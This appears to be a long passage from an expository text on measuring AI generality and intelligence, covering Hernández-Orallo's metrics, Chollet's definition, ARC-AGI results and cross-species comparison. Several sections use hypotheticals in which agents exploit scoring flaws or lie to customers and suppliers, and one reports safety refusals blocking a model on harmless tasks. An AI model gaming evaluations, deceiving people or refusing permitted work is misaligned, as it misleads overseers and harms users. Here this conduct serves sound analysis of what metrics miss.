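We can check this with an agent that always succeeds up to difficulty L and always fails above it. Its capability is L and its M is L²/2, so its spread is √(L² − L²), which is zero. Its generality is therefore one divided by zero, which the definition treats as infinite. Any other curve with the same area has some of its success at difficulties above L. This raises M without changing Ψ, so the spread is above zero and the generality is finite.

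To apply the formulas to agents A and B, suppose that two of the six tasks are easy (difficulty 0 to 1), two are medium (1 to 2) and two are hard (2 to 3), and that B's two complete failures are on the hard tasks.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on easy tasks | 0.625 | 1.000 |
| Success on medium tasks | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| Success on hard tasks | 0.625 | 0 |
| Capability (Ψ) | 1.875 | 1.875 |
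| Spread (S) | 1.45 | 0.33 |
| Generality (Γ) | 0.69 | 3.02 |

The agents have equal capability, but B is more than four times as general.

These values depend on the units of difficulty, so Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also use a normalised version that runs from −1 to +1. An agent whose success curve is a perfect step gets +1, one whose success does not depend on difficulty, like A, gets 0, and one that solves only the hardest tasks gets −1. They call agents with negative values "abstruse".

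Other researchers instead define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance, a definition quoted in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). With a target of 0.5, agent A succeeds on all six tasks and agent B on four. With a target of 0.75, A succeeds on only three and B still succeeds on four, so which agent is more general depends on the target.

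Even a small change to the formula matters. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, recommend that researchers evaluate language models for generality instead of intelligence. They argue, rightly, that two models with the same average are not equivalent if one fails only trivial tasks and the other only the hardest. But they define spread by how widely an agent's successes scatter around their own average difficulty:

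S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

Here h̄ is the average difficulty of the agent's successes. With this formula, an agent that is perfect up to difficulty 2 has a spread of 0.82, and one that is perfect up to difficulty 4 has a spread of 2.31, so the more capable agent counts as less general. An agent that solves only tasks between difficulties 9 and 10 has a spread of 0.29 and counts as more general than both. The 2021 formula gives the two perfect agents a spread of zero and the specialist a spread of 4.24, so it seems clearly preferable.

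### Weak generalists and strong specialists

An agent that solves every task up to difficulty 2 and none that are harder has infinite generality and a capability of 2. A specialist that solves 40% of the tasks at every difficulty from 0 to 10 has a capability of 4 and a generality of about 0.2. By this measure the specialist is twice as capable, even though it fails 60% of the easiest tasks.

Capability can also rise without any loss of generality. Hernández-Orallo's *I.G.* (2018), a working report on the metric, gives the example of two agents whose curves fall steeply at different points. Their capabilities are 10.50 and 14.51, but both have a spread of 0.25. In general, if an agent's curve shifts k units toward harder tasks without changing shape, its capability rises by k and its spread stays the same.

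General agents are easier to predict. If a fully general agent solves one task, it will solve every easier one. If two agents are both fully general, the more capable one solves everything the other does. We can't make either inference about the 40% specialist.

*I.G.* also offers a reason why generality might evolve. If the effort needed for a task equals its difficulty, an agent that already solves everything up to difficulty 10 needs 10.5 units of effort to learn all tasks between 10 and 11, which adds 1 to its capability. With the same effort, it could learn one task in ten between difficulties 10 and 17.6, but this would add only 0.76. The agent therefore does better to learn the easier tasks if all difficulties are equally likely and equally rewarding. An animal whose survival depends on a few hard tasks would do better to specialise.

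### What the measurements found

The clearest example of capability and generality differing involves letter series. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues took the C-test results of 48 people, added those of 12 computer programs, and used Levin's complexity measure for difficulty. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions did very well, with capabilities between 11 and 12, but were less general than most of the people. They could solve some difficult series of the type they were built for, but not simple series with other patterns. On 25 of the series, one person was more general but less capable than one of these programs.

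The other programs are a useful check on the metric. Some always answered with the same letter, and nearly all of these had low generality. The exception always answered "a", which happened to be correct for a few easy series, so luck can affect generality too. A pattern-inference program not designed for letter series scored near the middle of the human range on both capability and generality.

People are not always more general than machines. In an older benchmark that involved working out how to earn rewards in simple environments, people and Q-learning agents had similar capability, but the agents were more general.

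A group of 496 people tried 23 mazes in which they had to choose the route that collected the most dots. Their average normalised generality was 0.31, and about 13% of them had negative values, which means they tended to do worse on easier mazes. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that some people used strategies that suit only certain mazes, such as staying in the middle.

Another data set came from a study of object recognition in 1,472 people, five macaques and six types of neural network. A distorted picture appeared for a tenth of a second, and the subject then chose which of two objects it had shown. People as a group were both the most capable and the most general. People and monkeys always scored above 0.6 on the easiest pictures, but none of the networks did.

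Ten rats had the lowest average generality. They had to tell a new smell from those they had already met, with up to 72 smells to remember. Most of their curves were nearly flat, with a slight decline, which casts doubt on the idea of a fixed memory span. Researchers often summarise this test by the number of correct choices before the first mistake, which treats a rat's memory as perfect until it is full.

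The table shows most of the results. "Task" means difficulty came from features of the tasks, and "agents" means it came from how other agents performed.

| Test | Subjects | Source of difficulty | Mean normalised generality | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | Task | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | Task | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Object recognition | People, macaques, neural networks | Task | 0.54 | 0.92 |
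| Remembering smells | 10 rats | Task | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Classifying irises, first scale | 419 programs | Task | 0.75 | −0.32 |
| Classifying irises, second scale | 419 programs | Task | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| 2005 computer chess championship | 12 programs | Agents | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| Atari games, compared with a human | 23 AI systems | Agents | 0.88 | −0.01 |
| Atari games, by rank | 23 AI systems and a human | Agents | 0.83 | −0.17 |
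| General video game competition | 23 AI systems | Agents | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Physical reasoning | 53 orangutans | Agents | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Primate test battery | People, chimpanzees, orangutans | Agents | 0.91 | 0.14 |

The table leaves out a 2015 chess championship. The paper gives it the same two figures as the letter series but describes its players as more general than those of 2005, so the figures may be a copying error.

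High generality in these rows is partly a product of the method, so the scores for orangutans (0.74) and people solving mazes (0.31) do not show that orangutans are more general. When difficulty is measured by how often other agents fail, the average agent necessarily does worse on the tasks labelled hard. In some of these analyses, the researchers also turned each score into a series of pass marks, and an agent that clears a high mark has necessarily cleared the lower ones in the same game.

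### Does generality fall as capability rises?

The psychologist Charles Spearman found that scores on different mental tests had an average correlation of 0.78 in a low-ability group but only 0.47 in a group of normal ability. This suggested to him that general ability mattered less the more of it people had, a pattern psychologists call Spearman's law of diminishing returns.

Hernández-Orallo (2019) reviews the objections in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*. One is that the tests may have been too easy for the abler group, who could answer many questions without much thought. When Fogarty and Stankov gave that group harder problems in 1995, the pattern vanished, and the abler group even showed the higher correlations.

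The 2021 study also examined whether more capable individuals are less general. The correlations in the last column of the table suggest that they usually aren't. Most are small, and the only sizeable negative one is for irises on the first scale. The correlation of 0.92 for object recognition deserves little weight, because it comes from eight group averages over a narrow range of difficulty, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues say the set-up might have caused it.

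This is good evidence that an agent can gain capability without losing generality, but it does not refute Spearman's law, which concerns how strongly tests correlate within a group. The 2019 paper examined such correlations among artificial agents entered in a video game competition and among simple programs in tiny simulated worlds. It found no diminishing returns in either group, and no clear support for the opposite pattern.

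### How to decide what is difficult

Measurements of capability and generality depend heavily on the difficulty scale, as the iris results show. The 419 programs had to assign each of 150 flowers to one of three species. On one scale, a flower was difficult if many of the ten flowers most similar to it belonged to other species. On the other, difficulty was the number of conditions a decision tree needed to classify the flower. Switching from the first scale to the second changed the correlation between capability and generality from −0.32 to 0.11, even though the programs' answers were the same. The most capable program changed from a neural network to a linear discriminant, a much simpler method, and the most general program also changed.

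The spacing of the difficulty scale can also change which agent ranks as more capable. Suppose one agent solves everything up to difficulty 4 and nothing harder, and another solves half the tasks at every difficulty up to 9 and nothing harder. Their capabilities are 4 and 4.5. If we replace every difficulty by its square root, the tasks stay in the same order, but the capabilities become 2 and 1.5, so the first agent is now ahead. An agent that solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it will still do so on the new scale, but rankings that involve other kinds of agents may change.

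Difficulty can be measured by a feature of the task itself, such as the number of smells to remember or the amount of distortion in a picture. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) defines difficulty more generally, as the logarithm of the number of computational steps needed to find an acceptable solution, including the steps spent trying and checking candidates. A scale like this does not change when new agents are added.

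Difficulty applies better to kinds of task than to single questions. Sorting the letters "gabcdef" looks easier than sorting "gdaefcb", since only one letter is out of place, but whether it takes less work depends on the sorting method. Any single question is also trivial for an agent that has memorised its answer. The same paper concludes that the difficulty of a question makes sense only relative to a larger task with many possible questions.

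Definitions based on computation also depend on the choice of reference machine, though less severely. A 50-bit translator, which could change an environment's weight by a factor of a quadrillion, moves a task on a difficulty scale by at most about 50 units. That shift is still large in practice, because average human results on the C-test correspond to a capability of about 10.

The alternative is to infer difficulty from a population's failures. Researchers can do this for almost any test, but the scale then depends on which agents are in the population. If three of four agents solve task X and fail task Y, while the fourth does the reverse, X counts as easy, Y counts as hard, and the fourth agent looks abstruse. After six copies of the fourth agent are added, seven of the ten agents fail X, so X becomes the hard task and the original three look abstruse. This can happen with AI systems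 because programs, unlike rats, can be copied. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) adds that the set of AI systems is small and always changing, so difficulties based on it may shift too often to be useful.

It also matters whether the population consists of people or machines. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected short tasks that people find simple, and had four people try each of 315 candidate tasks. The people were least accurate in mathematics and reasoning, at 76% and 77%, and most accurate in vision, at 84%. Eighteen AI models were most accurate in mathematics, at 98%, and least accurate in vision, at 83%. Across 19 types of task, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. The researchers deliberately chose tasks that made models fail, and the models' scores come from a smaller selection of those tasks, so the correlation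 for tasks in general may be quite different.

Other studies, which didn't depend on that selection, also find a weak match between what is difficult for humans and what is difficult for models. *RIDE* (2025) estimated the difficulty of 2,000 mathematics questions from the answers of 35 models and found a correlation of only 0.34 with human ratings. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports little or no positive correlation between human and model difficulty on most of its data sets. According to *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), questions that are hard for students are often trivial for models, and the models' estimates of difficulty agree more with one another than with the students' results.

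A model that reasons well but miscounts the mugs in a photograph will not seem very general on a difficulty scale based on human failures, because it fails a question that people find easy. It may seem quite general on a scale based on models' failures, where people will fail some of the easy questions. A claim that models are more general than people, or the reverse, means little unless we know which scale it uses.

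### What generality can and cannot detect

Even the best models still fail on some easy tasks, and measuring generality helps find these failures. Kelly and colleagues wrote four closely related versions of each of their final 136 tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5 was right 91.2%. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often each model would get all four versions right four times in a row. The estimate was 92.4% for Astra but only 63.0% for Opus.

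A curve cannot show whether such failures are blind spots or random slips. An agent that gets a random 62.5% of questions right at every level has the same curve as agent A, which fails because it can't do one kind of problem. Repeating the questions helps distinguish blind spots from random slips. Across the models Kelly and colleagues tested, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

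Low generality can also reveal tricks that work only on some tasks. Suppose an agent honestly solves every task up to difficulty 4, and a flaw in the scoring lets it pass one in ten of the tasks between 4 and 10. The trick raises its capability from 4 to 4.6, but its generality drops from infinite to about 0.56. But if the flaw lets it pass every task up to difficulty 10, the agent gets a capability of 10 and infinite generality.

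A bundle of special-purpose programs can also count as general, provided it has no gaps among the easier tasks. The metric doesn't depend on how an agent succeeds, so Block's complete lookup table would count too. Hernández-Orallo estimates how much memory this would take. If difficulty is the length in bits of the shortest solution, and the solutions have nothing in common, storing all those up to level L takes (L − 1) × 2^(L+1) + 2 bits. That is about 18,000 bits for level 10, 40 million for level 20 and 86 trillion for level 40. High capability combined with high generality is therefore better evidence against memorised answers than either alone, at least if we know how much memory the agent has.

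Neither capability nor generality shows whether an agent succeeded by deceit. For example, two sellers might face customers of increasing difficulty. The first is honest and persuades everyone up to difficulty 3, while the second lies and persuades everyone up to difficulty 4. Both success curves are perfect steps, so both sellers have infinite generality, and the second seller's lies count as extra capability.

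Honesty can make an agent look less general. If lying is the only way to persuade some of the easy customers, an honest seller will fail with them, which looks the same on the curve as being unable to do an easy task. Something similar happened to Claude Opus 5.5 in the tests by Kelly and colleagues. Safety refusals stopped 1.6% of its attempts at these harmless tasks, though it may have been able to do the tasks it refused. Its figure of 63.0% would have been 67.4% if the refused attempts had counted as correct.

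## Skill already acquired and the ability to acquire it

A success curve shows what an agent can do when tested, but not how much training it needed to reach that level. Two agents could have identical curves even if one learned the tasks in an afternoon and the other practised for thousands of simulated years. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that intelligence lies in the process of learning and that skill is only its product.

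### Two ways to buy skill

The AI researcher François Chollet took "achieve goals" in Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence to be about skill, and "in a wide range of environments" to be about adapting to the unfamiliar. He thought AI researchers had mostly measured skill.

A person's skill is good evidence of their ability to learn. A strong chess player must have learned the game, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. But developers can give a machine the same skill without that ability, either by building in knowledge, as IBM's engineers did with Deep Blue, or by supplying more data. Chollet describes a program that stores situations from a video game, each with a good response, and handles a new situation by copying the response from the most similar stored one. With enough examples, it can master any game for which developers can generate unlimited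 data, but more examples don't improve its crude method of handling unfamiliar situations.

Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, a system that played a restricted version of the video game Dota 2, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of the public being able to play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to win.

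Chollet concludes that no single task demonstrates intelligence, unless the task is to learn a broad range of new skills. Testing a system on more tasks does not help much if its developers know the tasks in advance, since they can write a program for each, as with the bundle of programs for IQ questions. Chollet therefore wants tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen.

### The definition part by part

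Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a learner gains relative to its built-in knowledge and experience. He separates the learner from the "skill program" it produces after practising a task, and the test evaluates only the program. With a neural network, the training procedure is the learner and the trained network is the skill program.

The first part of the definition is the scope, meaning which tasks count and how much we value each. Human abilities have a limited scope too. People are close to optimal at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but when they have to find the longest route, they do worse than a very simple method that always goes to the farthest remaining point. Chollet therefore rejects Legg and Hutter's universal scale and limits his scope to tasks that matter to humans, a choice he admits is subjective.

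The other parts use Kolmogorov complexity. Let s be the shortest program that performs a task well enough, and K(s) its length in bits. K(s | x) is the number of bits still needed to produce s if we already have x. Three quantities follow, each as a share of K(s):

- Priors (P): the part of the solution that the learner has before it starts, or [K(s) − K(s | starting state)] / K(s).
- Experience (E): the relevant information that each round of practice offers and the learner has not yet absorbed, added up over all rounds.
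- Generalisation difficulty (GD): the part still missing when we combine the learner's starting state with the simplest program that does perfectly in practice, or K(s | practice program, starting state) / K(s).

A learner's score on one task is then

value × skill × GD / (P + E)

Chollet averages this over the possible courses of practice, counting zero for any in which the learner fails to reach the required skill. He then averages the results over all the tasks in the scope.

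Generalisation difficulty is the least obvious part. In Chollet's example, a learner labelling points on a line sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true, but the test point, −0.1, is also true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right, because it keeps information that the simplest rule discards.

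This conflicts with the role of Occam's razor in Legg and Hutter's measure. In Chollet's formula, a task has zero generalisation difficulty and adds nothing to the score if the simplest rule that fits the practice examples also works in the test. Continuing 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 would add nothing, and nor would continuing a much harder sequence whose simplest rule takes hours to find. Chollet's reason is that such a task involves no real uncertainty. But finding the simplest rule can take a lot of thought, which the formula leaves out because it measures information and not computation.

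### The same skill from different amounts of practice

Suppose the shortest good strategy for a card game takes 1,000 bits, and two agents each start with 200 of those bits. Ten practice deals reveal 80 more bits each, which supplies the remaining 800. The simplest program that plays those ten deals perfectly contains only 300 of the 800 bits and omits the other 500, so the generalisation difficulty is 500/1,000, or 0.5.

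The fast learner absorbs each deal the first time, while the slow learner must play a deal ten times before it absorbs anything, so the same 80 bits count as new experience ten times. A third agent has 900 bits built in and needs only two deals to pick up the last 100. The simplest program keeps 50 of those 100 bits. All three agents end up playing equally well, and we can set value and skill to 1.

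| Agent | Deals played | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 10 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Slow learner | 100 | 0.2 | 8.0 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Mostly built in | 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A test of skill would rank the three agents equally, and a count of practice deals would put the third first. Chollet's formula puts the fast learner far ahead of the other two.

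An agent that starts with the complete strategy has a generalisation difficulty of zero, so it scores zero however well it plays. Block's lookup table would also score zero. The definition therefore handles stored answers much better than a measure based on success alone, provided we know what the agent started with.

### The ARC puzzles

Nobody can calculate the formula, because it depends on finding shortest programs. In the same paper, Chollet introduced a practical test with 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of "before" and "after" grids, then a new "before" grid. The test-taker has to work out the rule, such as a red shape sliding across the grid until it touches a blue one, and construct the new "after" grid, including its size. Every square must be correct, and the test-taker gets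 three attempts.

The design tries to control each part of the definition:

- Scope: puzzles that people can solve without training.
- Priors: only knowledge that developmental psychologists think people have from birth, about objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry. The puzzles use no words or learned symbols such as arrows.
- Experience: a few examples per puzzle, of a kind that developers cannot easily mass-produce.
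- Generalisation difficulty: a different rule for each puzzle, with 200 puzzles kept secret.

Chollet acknowledged that he had not measured how much generalisation the puzzles required, or shown that success on them predicted success at anything else. He also thought a better test would let the test-taker ask for more examples and would measure how much feedback it needed.

The ARC Prize Foundation now runs the tests. ARC-AGI-2, the version used in its 2025 contest, kept the grid puzzles. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 Leaderboard* explains that the second version requires high efficiency as well as high adaptability. ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games that have no instructions. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues write that an agent receives a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and a list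 of allowed actions. It has to discover the rules and even the goal by acting.

The score compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with the number taken by people playing for the first time. An agent gets 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as this human baseline. This is closer to Chollet's definition than the earlier versions, because the agent gains experience with every action. However, the score counts actions instead of information, so an action that teaches the agent something counts the same as a wasted one.

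### What people and systems score

People do well on all three versions, but the human figures are not directly comparable. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles of the first version scored 97% and 98%. For the second, between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two solved it. This shows that every puzzle is solvable, but not that a typical person would solve them all. If ten people tried each puzzle and only two solved it, the average score would be 20%. People can complete every game in the third version.

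AI systems were far behind on ARC-AGI-2 until recently. The winner of the 2025 contest scored 24%, at $0.20 per puzzle. That December, The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reported that a system built by the start-up Poetiq had scored 75% on the public puzzles, for under $8 each. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that the best score on the private puzzles in the 2026 contest was 91.25%, and that four teams passed 85%.

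Contest rules limit computing costs by fixing the hardware. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard using four graphics processors for twelve hours. That is an average of at most 12 minutes on one processor for each of the contest's 240 hidden puzzles.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The best verified result was 0.51% in March 2026 and 7.78% in July. By December, one model had reached 100% and two others had come within three points of it, but only when a "provider adapter" preserved their reasoning from one move to the next. In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it saves.

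| Model | Standard set-up | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports that the entire run cost about $26,000 for the 62.7% score and $19,000 for the 99.9% score. More thinking per move made the standard run cheaper. At medium effort, it cost about $48,000 and scored only 38.6%, because the model took more actions. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels by writing down each game's rules in its own shorthand and planning with them.

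On the public games, some systems cost much less. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists one that scored 99.0% for $400 and another that scored 100% for $2,986. But Chollet's original objection applies to scores on public games. ARC Prize's own entry scored 95.3% with as much human intelligence as possible built into the surrounding software. Hidden games are better evidence because developers cannot prepare for each one.

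### How much of the score belongs to the model

The gap in scores between the two set-ups makes it hard to say what the test measures. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company was puzzled by the low scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level. When Sol could retain its reasoning and compress long histories, it completed all six levels.

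Zeng and colleagues built software that makes the same model, Sol, write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything it has seen, and use it to plan. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35%, partly because the software replayed games Sol had done badly on and kept the better result.

So a low score can be a false negative. A model may learn poorly only because it loses its reasoning after every move. If we count memory as part of the agent, as we do for people, the higher scores are the relevant ones. The standard set-up is more useful for comparing models on equal terms, but its scores partly reflect how well each model takes notes.

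### Measuring priors and experience

A high score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that an agent learns new games from few actions, given what it already knows. Chollet's definition also takes that prior knowledge into account. Language models have learned from vast amounts of text, and anything in it that helps with a puzzle counts as priors. The people in the baseline had a lifetime of seeing objects move and playing games. Nobody has calculated how much prior knowledge either the models or the people have, so we don't know whether Astra is more efficient than a person in Chollet's sense, even though it needs fewer actions.

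Chollet accepts that fully measuring prior knowledge is impractical. He recommends comparing only agents whose priors are similar, which excludes most comparisons between people and today's language models.

Some researchers limit priors by training models from scratch. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, describes a small neural network trained only on the puzzles, in an hour and a half on one graphics processor. It scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal mentions a larger network, also trained from scratch, that reached 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. Either might beat the contest winners in skill gained per unit of information. Vakde argues that ARC remains a useful test of data efficiency if we exclude language models and systems with a lot of human knowledge or artificial training data.

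Cost per task is easier to measure, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* calls its relation to performance "a key measure of efficiency". But this differs from efficiency in learning. If the price of computing halves, every system costs half as much to run without learning any better. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a program without neural networks that solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. The program relies on pattern-matchers they based on the same innate human knowledge that the puzzles assume. Under Chollet's formula, those pattern-matchers would count as priors, and the price would not matter.

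Counting priors can also produce odd rankings. Chen objects that defining intelligence as learning efficiency places children above adults, and Chollet's formula can do this. Suppose a child starts with 100 bits of a 1,000-bit solution and an adult with 600. Both absorb everything the first time, and the simplest practice program contains half of what each learns. The generalisation difficulty is then 0.45 for the child and 0.20 for the adult. Their scores equal these values because priors and experience add up to 1 for both. The adult therefore scores lower despite needing less than half as much practice.

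A defender could reply that we should test both on something equally new to them. This works if the adult's advantage is knowledge of similar games, but less well if the adult has learned a method of learning, such as testing one idea at a time. Chollet says that innate learning strategies are part of intelligence and that a test should not control for them. But his formula counts all relevant information in the learner's starting state as priors, which seems to include its learning strategies.

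### Adaptation with too little knowledge and time

Pei Wang, who applied Carnap's criteria to definitions of AI, defines intelligence in a way that doesn't require this kind of accounting. He defines it as a system's ability to adapt to its surroundings even though its knowledge and resources are insufficient. Insufficient knowledge means the system is open to tasks and facts that nobody prepared it for. Insufficient resources means it has finite processing power and has to respond in real time.

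Suppose two drivers have to cross an unfamiliar city. One has live traffic data and a program that has already computed the fastest route. The other has half a map and must set off at once. She guesses that the main roads lead to the centre, notices when a street doesn't fit her guess, and arrives twenty minutes after the first driver. The first driver achieved the goal better, but on Wang's view the second driver's trip is evidence of intelligence, while following the computed route involved none because the first driver already had everything needed.

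AIXI gets the top score on Legg and Hutter's measure, but it doesn't qualify as intelligent under this definition. Although it lacks knowledge of its environment, it has unlimited computing power. A program that sorts a list by a method known to work doesn't qualify either. Chollet similarly says that a provably correct sorting program does not generalise, because it faces no uncertainty.

Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis asked several hundred people how much they agreed with published definitions of intelligence, and Wang's definition received the most agreement of those for machine intelligence. This is good evidence that the definition fits how people in the field use the word, and so meets Carnap's requirement of similarity. It is weaker evidence that the definition would make a good measure, since people can agree with a definition without agreeing on how to apply it.

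Unlike Chollet, Wang gives no formula for scoring an agent. To judge whether the second driver used her half-map well, we have to compare her route with others she could have chosen given what she knew. That comparison still depends on success, but on the success one could expect with the same knowledge and time. Wang and Chollet both judge success relative to what an agent had to work with, but Wang also counts time and computing power.

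### A knack for one kind of puzzle

People who practise memorising digits don't get better at memorising letters, and an agent might likewise be good at ARC puzzles and little else. Keeping the puzzles secret prevents developers from storing the answers, but they can still study that kind of puzzle. Frieder attributes high scores to many complementary choices in design, training and hardware use rather than any single component. That seems more like good engineering for a contest than the discovery of a general way to learn.

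Chollet predicted in 2019 that a system that matched people on ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He called the prediction highly speculative and compared it to the psychologist Allen Newell's 1973 hopes for chess. Newell expected that a machine would need planning, learning and other general abilities to play chess well, but Deep Blue played well without most of them.

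The move to ARC-AGI-3 was a partial test of Chollet's prediction. By December 2025, a system using GPT-5.2 had solved 75% of the public ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1% on the new games the next spring. Success with the puzzles had apparently not carried over to games that used the same basic knowledge. But the test set-up may have caused part of that failure, since changes in software alone later produced large gains.

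The puzzles do seem to measure a real ability to infer unfamiliar rules. The systems that do best on ARC-AGI-3 form hypotheses about the rules, test them and discard those that fail, which is what the games were meant to require. The models in the table are general-purpose products rather than puzzle-solving programs. However, the puzzles leave out a lot of human learning, such as picking up a language or a manual skill. ARC Prize plans a fourth version for early 2027, which will test whether systems can invent new ideas.

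### When a slow learner is worth more

Chollet accepts that skill is the right thing to measure if we only want a particular task done. A hospital choosing software to read X-rays has little reason to care whether the software learned from a thousand images or a hundred million, as long as it works on the hospital's patients.

Slow learning also matters less for software because people can copy a trained program. In the card game example, the slow learner needed 100 deals and the fast one needed ten. If we copy the slow learner to 1,000 machines after its training, the total is still 100 deals. A thousand people who each needed ten deals would need 10,000 in total. Learning speed matters more when no practice is available, as with a new disease or an opponent who keeps changing tactics.

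Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that definitions of intelligence based on performance and those based on skill acquisition measure different quantities. The paper considers the claim that AI systems already have general intelligence because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim under performance-based definitions but not under those based on skill acquisition. Some of that evidence is now out of date because scores have improved, but the distinction still matters. A system's current skill indicates what it can do next week, but how it will cope with a new job depends on how it learns.

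### Learning to exploit

Chollet's definition does not address cunning. Suppose two agents enter an unfamiliar simulated market, where the task counts as solved if an agent makes a profit of $5,000. This is possible only by deceiving suppliers. Within ten deals, both agents learn which suppliers believe whatever they are told. One agent lies to those suppliers and reaches the threshold, while the other refuses to lie and never does. The task therefore adds nothing to the second agent's score, although it learned just as much and just as fast.

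The definition can exclude some kinds of cheating. An agent that copies a cheat from a teammate's record already has the solution, so the generalisation difficulty is close to zero and the agent gets little credit. But an agent that invents a cheat for a system it has never encountered could get a lot. We could give dishonest profits no value when we choose the scope, but the score would still mix ability with willingness, as it does when we change the rewards in Legg and Hutter's measure.

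This hardly affects the grid puzzles, where there is nobody to deceive and an answer counts only if the grid is exactly right. The games in ARC-AGI-3 also involve nobody to deceive, but they have no stated rules. If an agent finds a shortcut the designers didn't intend and finishes a level in half the usual moves, its score goes up, and nothing in the game distinguishes exploiting a loophole from discovering a rule.

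## Comparing humans, animals and machines

People and language models bring such different knowledge to an unfamiliar game that it is hard to say which learns more efficiently. Comparisons that include animals are even harder, because the agents may also differ in their senses, bodies, motivation, tools and understanding of what the tester wants. A gap between two scores is evidence of a gap in cognitive capability only if none of these differences explains it.

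### What a common scale has to hold constant

Legg and Hutter note that rats learn some relationships much more easily through smell than through their other senses. Suppose a rat has to learn which of two doors hides food, and after a day's training it chooses correctly 90% of the time if the doors smell different, but only 60% if they differ in brightness. Two testers, one using smell and the other brightness, could reach very different conclusions about how well rats learn. Using the same doors for every species wouldn't make the comparison fair, since a person would probably do better with brightness than with smell.

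More trials don't remove this kind of error. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, explain why for AI systems. In the simplest theory of testing, a score is the test-taker's true level plus random errors, which cancel out over many questions. But an AI system's answers also shift systematically with the wording of a question, the system's settings and the surrounding instructions. If one style of wording lowers a model's score by 10 points, a test with a thousand questions in that style will still underestimate the model by 10 points.

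Jo and Wilson also show that an assumption from human testing can fail for machines. Psychologists learn something about a person's effort and fluency from how long they take to answer a question. But an AI system may answer slowly because of its hardware or a slow network, so giving people and machines the same time limit doesn't necessarily make a test fair.

Motivation and understanding are especially hard to control in animals. A rat that has just eaten may ignore doors that lead to food. Nobody can tell it what the goal is, so the tester has to reward correct choices until it learns. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?*, describe infant chimpanzees that had to pick whichever of two items matched a third, a rule a person could have learned from one sentence. The chimpanzees took 816 trials to get about 85% right, and then did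 equally well with new items almost immediately. A low score after 100 trials would not have shown that they couldn't recognise a match.

Tools and practice can also distort a comparison. For example, a child who often plays video games has an advantage in a virtual maze, but that advantage may have little to do with spatial reasoning.

It is also unclear how to check whether an intelligence test for animals works. Psychologists can compare children's IQ scores with their later school results, but animals have no obvious equivalent. Legg and Hutter point out that if success were measured by number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth. Bacteria achieve this one goal largely by dividing quickly, and we can learn almost nothing from their number of descendants about how well they would achieve other goals.

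### Macphail's hypothesis

Comparative psychologists use the term contextual variables for influences on performance other than intellect, such as perception and motivation. In *Vertebrate Intelligence* (1985), the psychologist Euan Macphail argued that researchers had found it difficult to show that any difference in performance between species came from intellect, when it might come from these variables. He therefore proposed that vertebrates other than humans do not differ in intelligence. On this view, a goldfish, a pigeon and a chimpanzee are equally intelligent, and humans differ from all three because only humans have a special capacity for language.

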